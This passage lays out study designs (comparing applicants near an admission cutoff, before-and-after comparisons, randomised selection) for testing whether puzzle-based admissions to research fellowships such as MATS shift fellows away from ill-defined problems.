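Suppose that 22 per cent of applicants just above the line later work on ill-defined problems, against 30 per cent of those just below, and that 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are admitted. Dividing the 8-point difference in later work by the 40-point difference in admission rates gives 0.2, so admission lowers the chance of working on an ill-defined problem by 20 percentage points. Detecting this effect reliably would take about 470 applicants on each side of the line, which means combining several years of applications.

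This comparison would show whether a programme steers the people it admits, but not whether it admits the wrong people, because the two groups have nearly the same scores. To study that, researchers could compare the topics cohorts choose before and after a programme changes its test. Suppose the share of fellows who choose ill-defined problems falls from 30 to 20 per cent after a programme adds a puzzle test, and from 30 to 26 per cent at a similar programme that changed nothing. The test may then explain 6 points of the 10-point fall. MATS added a reasoning test for the cohort that starts in January 2027, but it had reorganised its whole review of applications only one cohort earlier, so the test's effect would be hard to isolate.

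A programme could get a cleaner answer by randomly splitting its applicants into two groups. It would select the same number of fellows from each, judging one group mainly by puzzle scores and the other mainly by how well they formulate problems. Mentors wouldn't know how each fellow was selected. With 60 fellows from each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more in their later topics. Pooling five such cohorts would lower that threshold to about 10 points. The study would have to follow the fellows for several years, until they could choose their own problems, because first projects usually come from mentors.

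Even this experiment would miss the people who never apply. To include them, the programme could mention olympiads in its advertisements at some randomly chosen universities but not at others. It could then compare who applied and which problems they said they wanted to work on.
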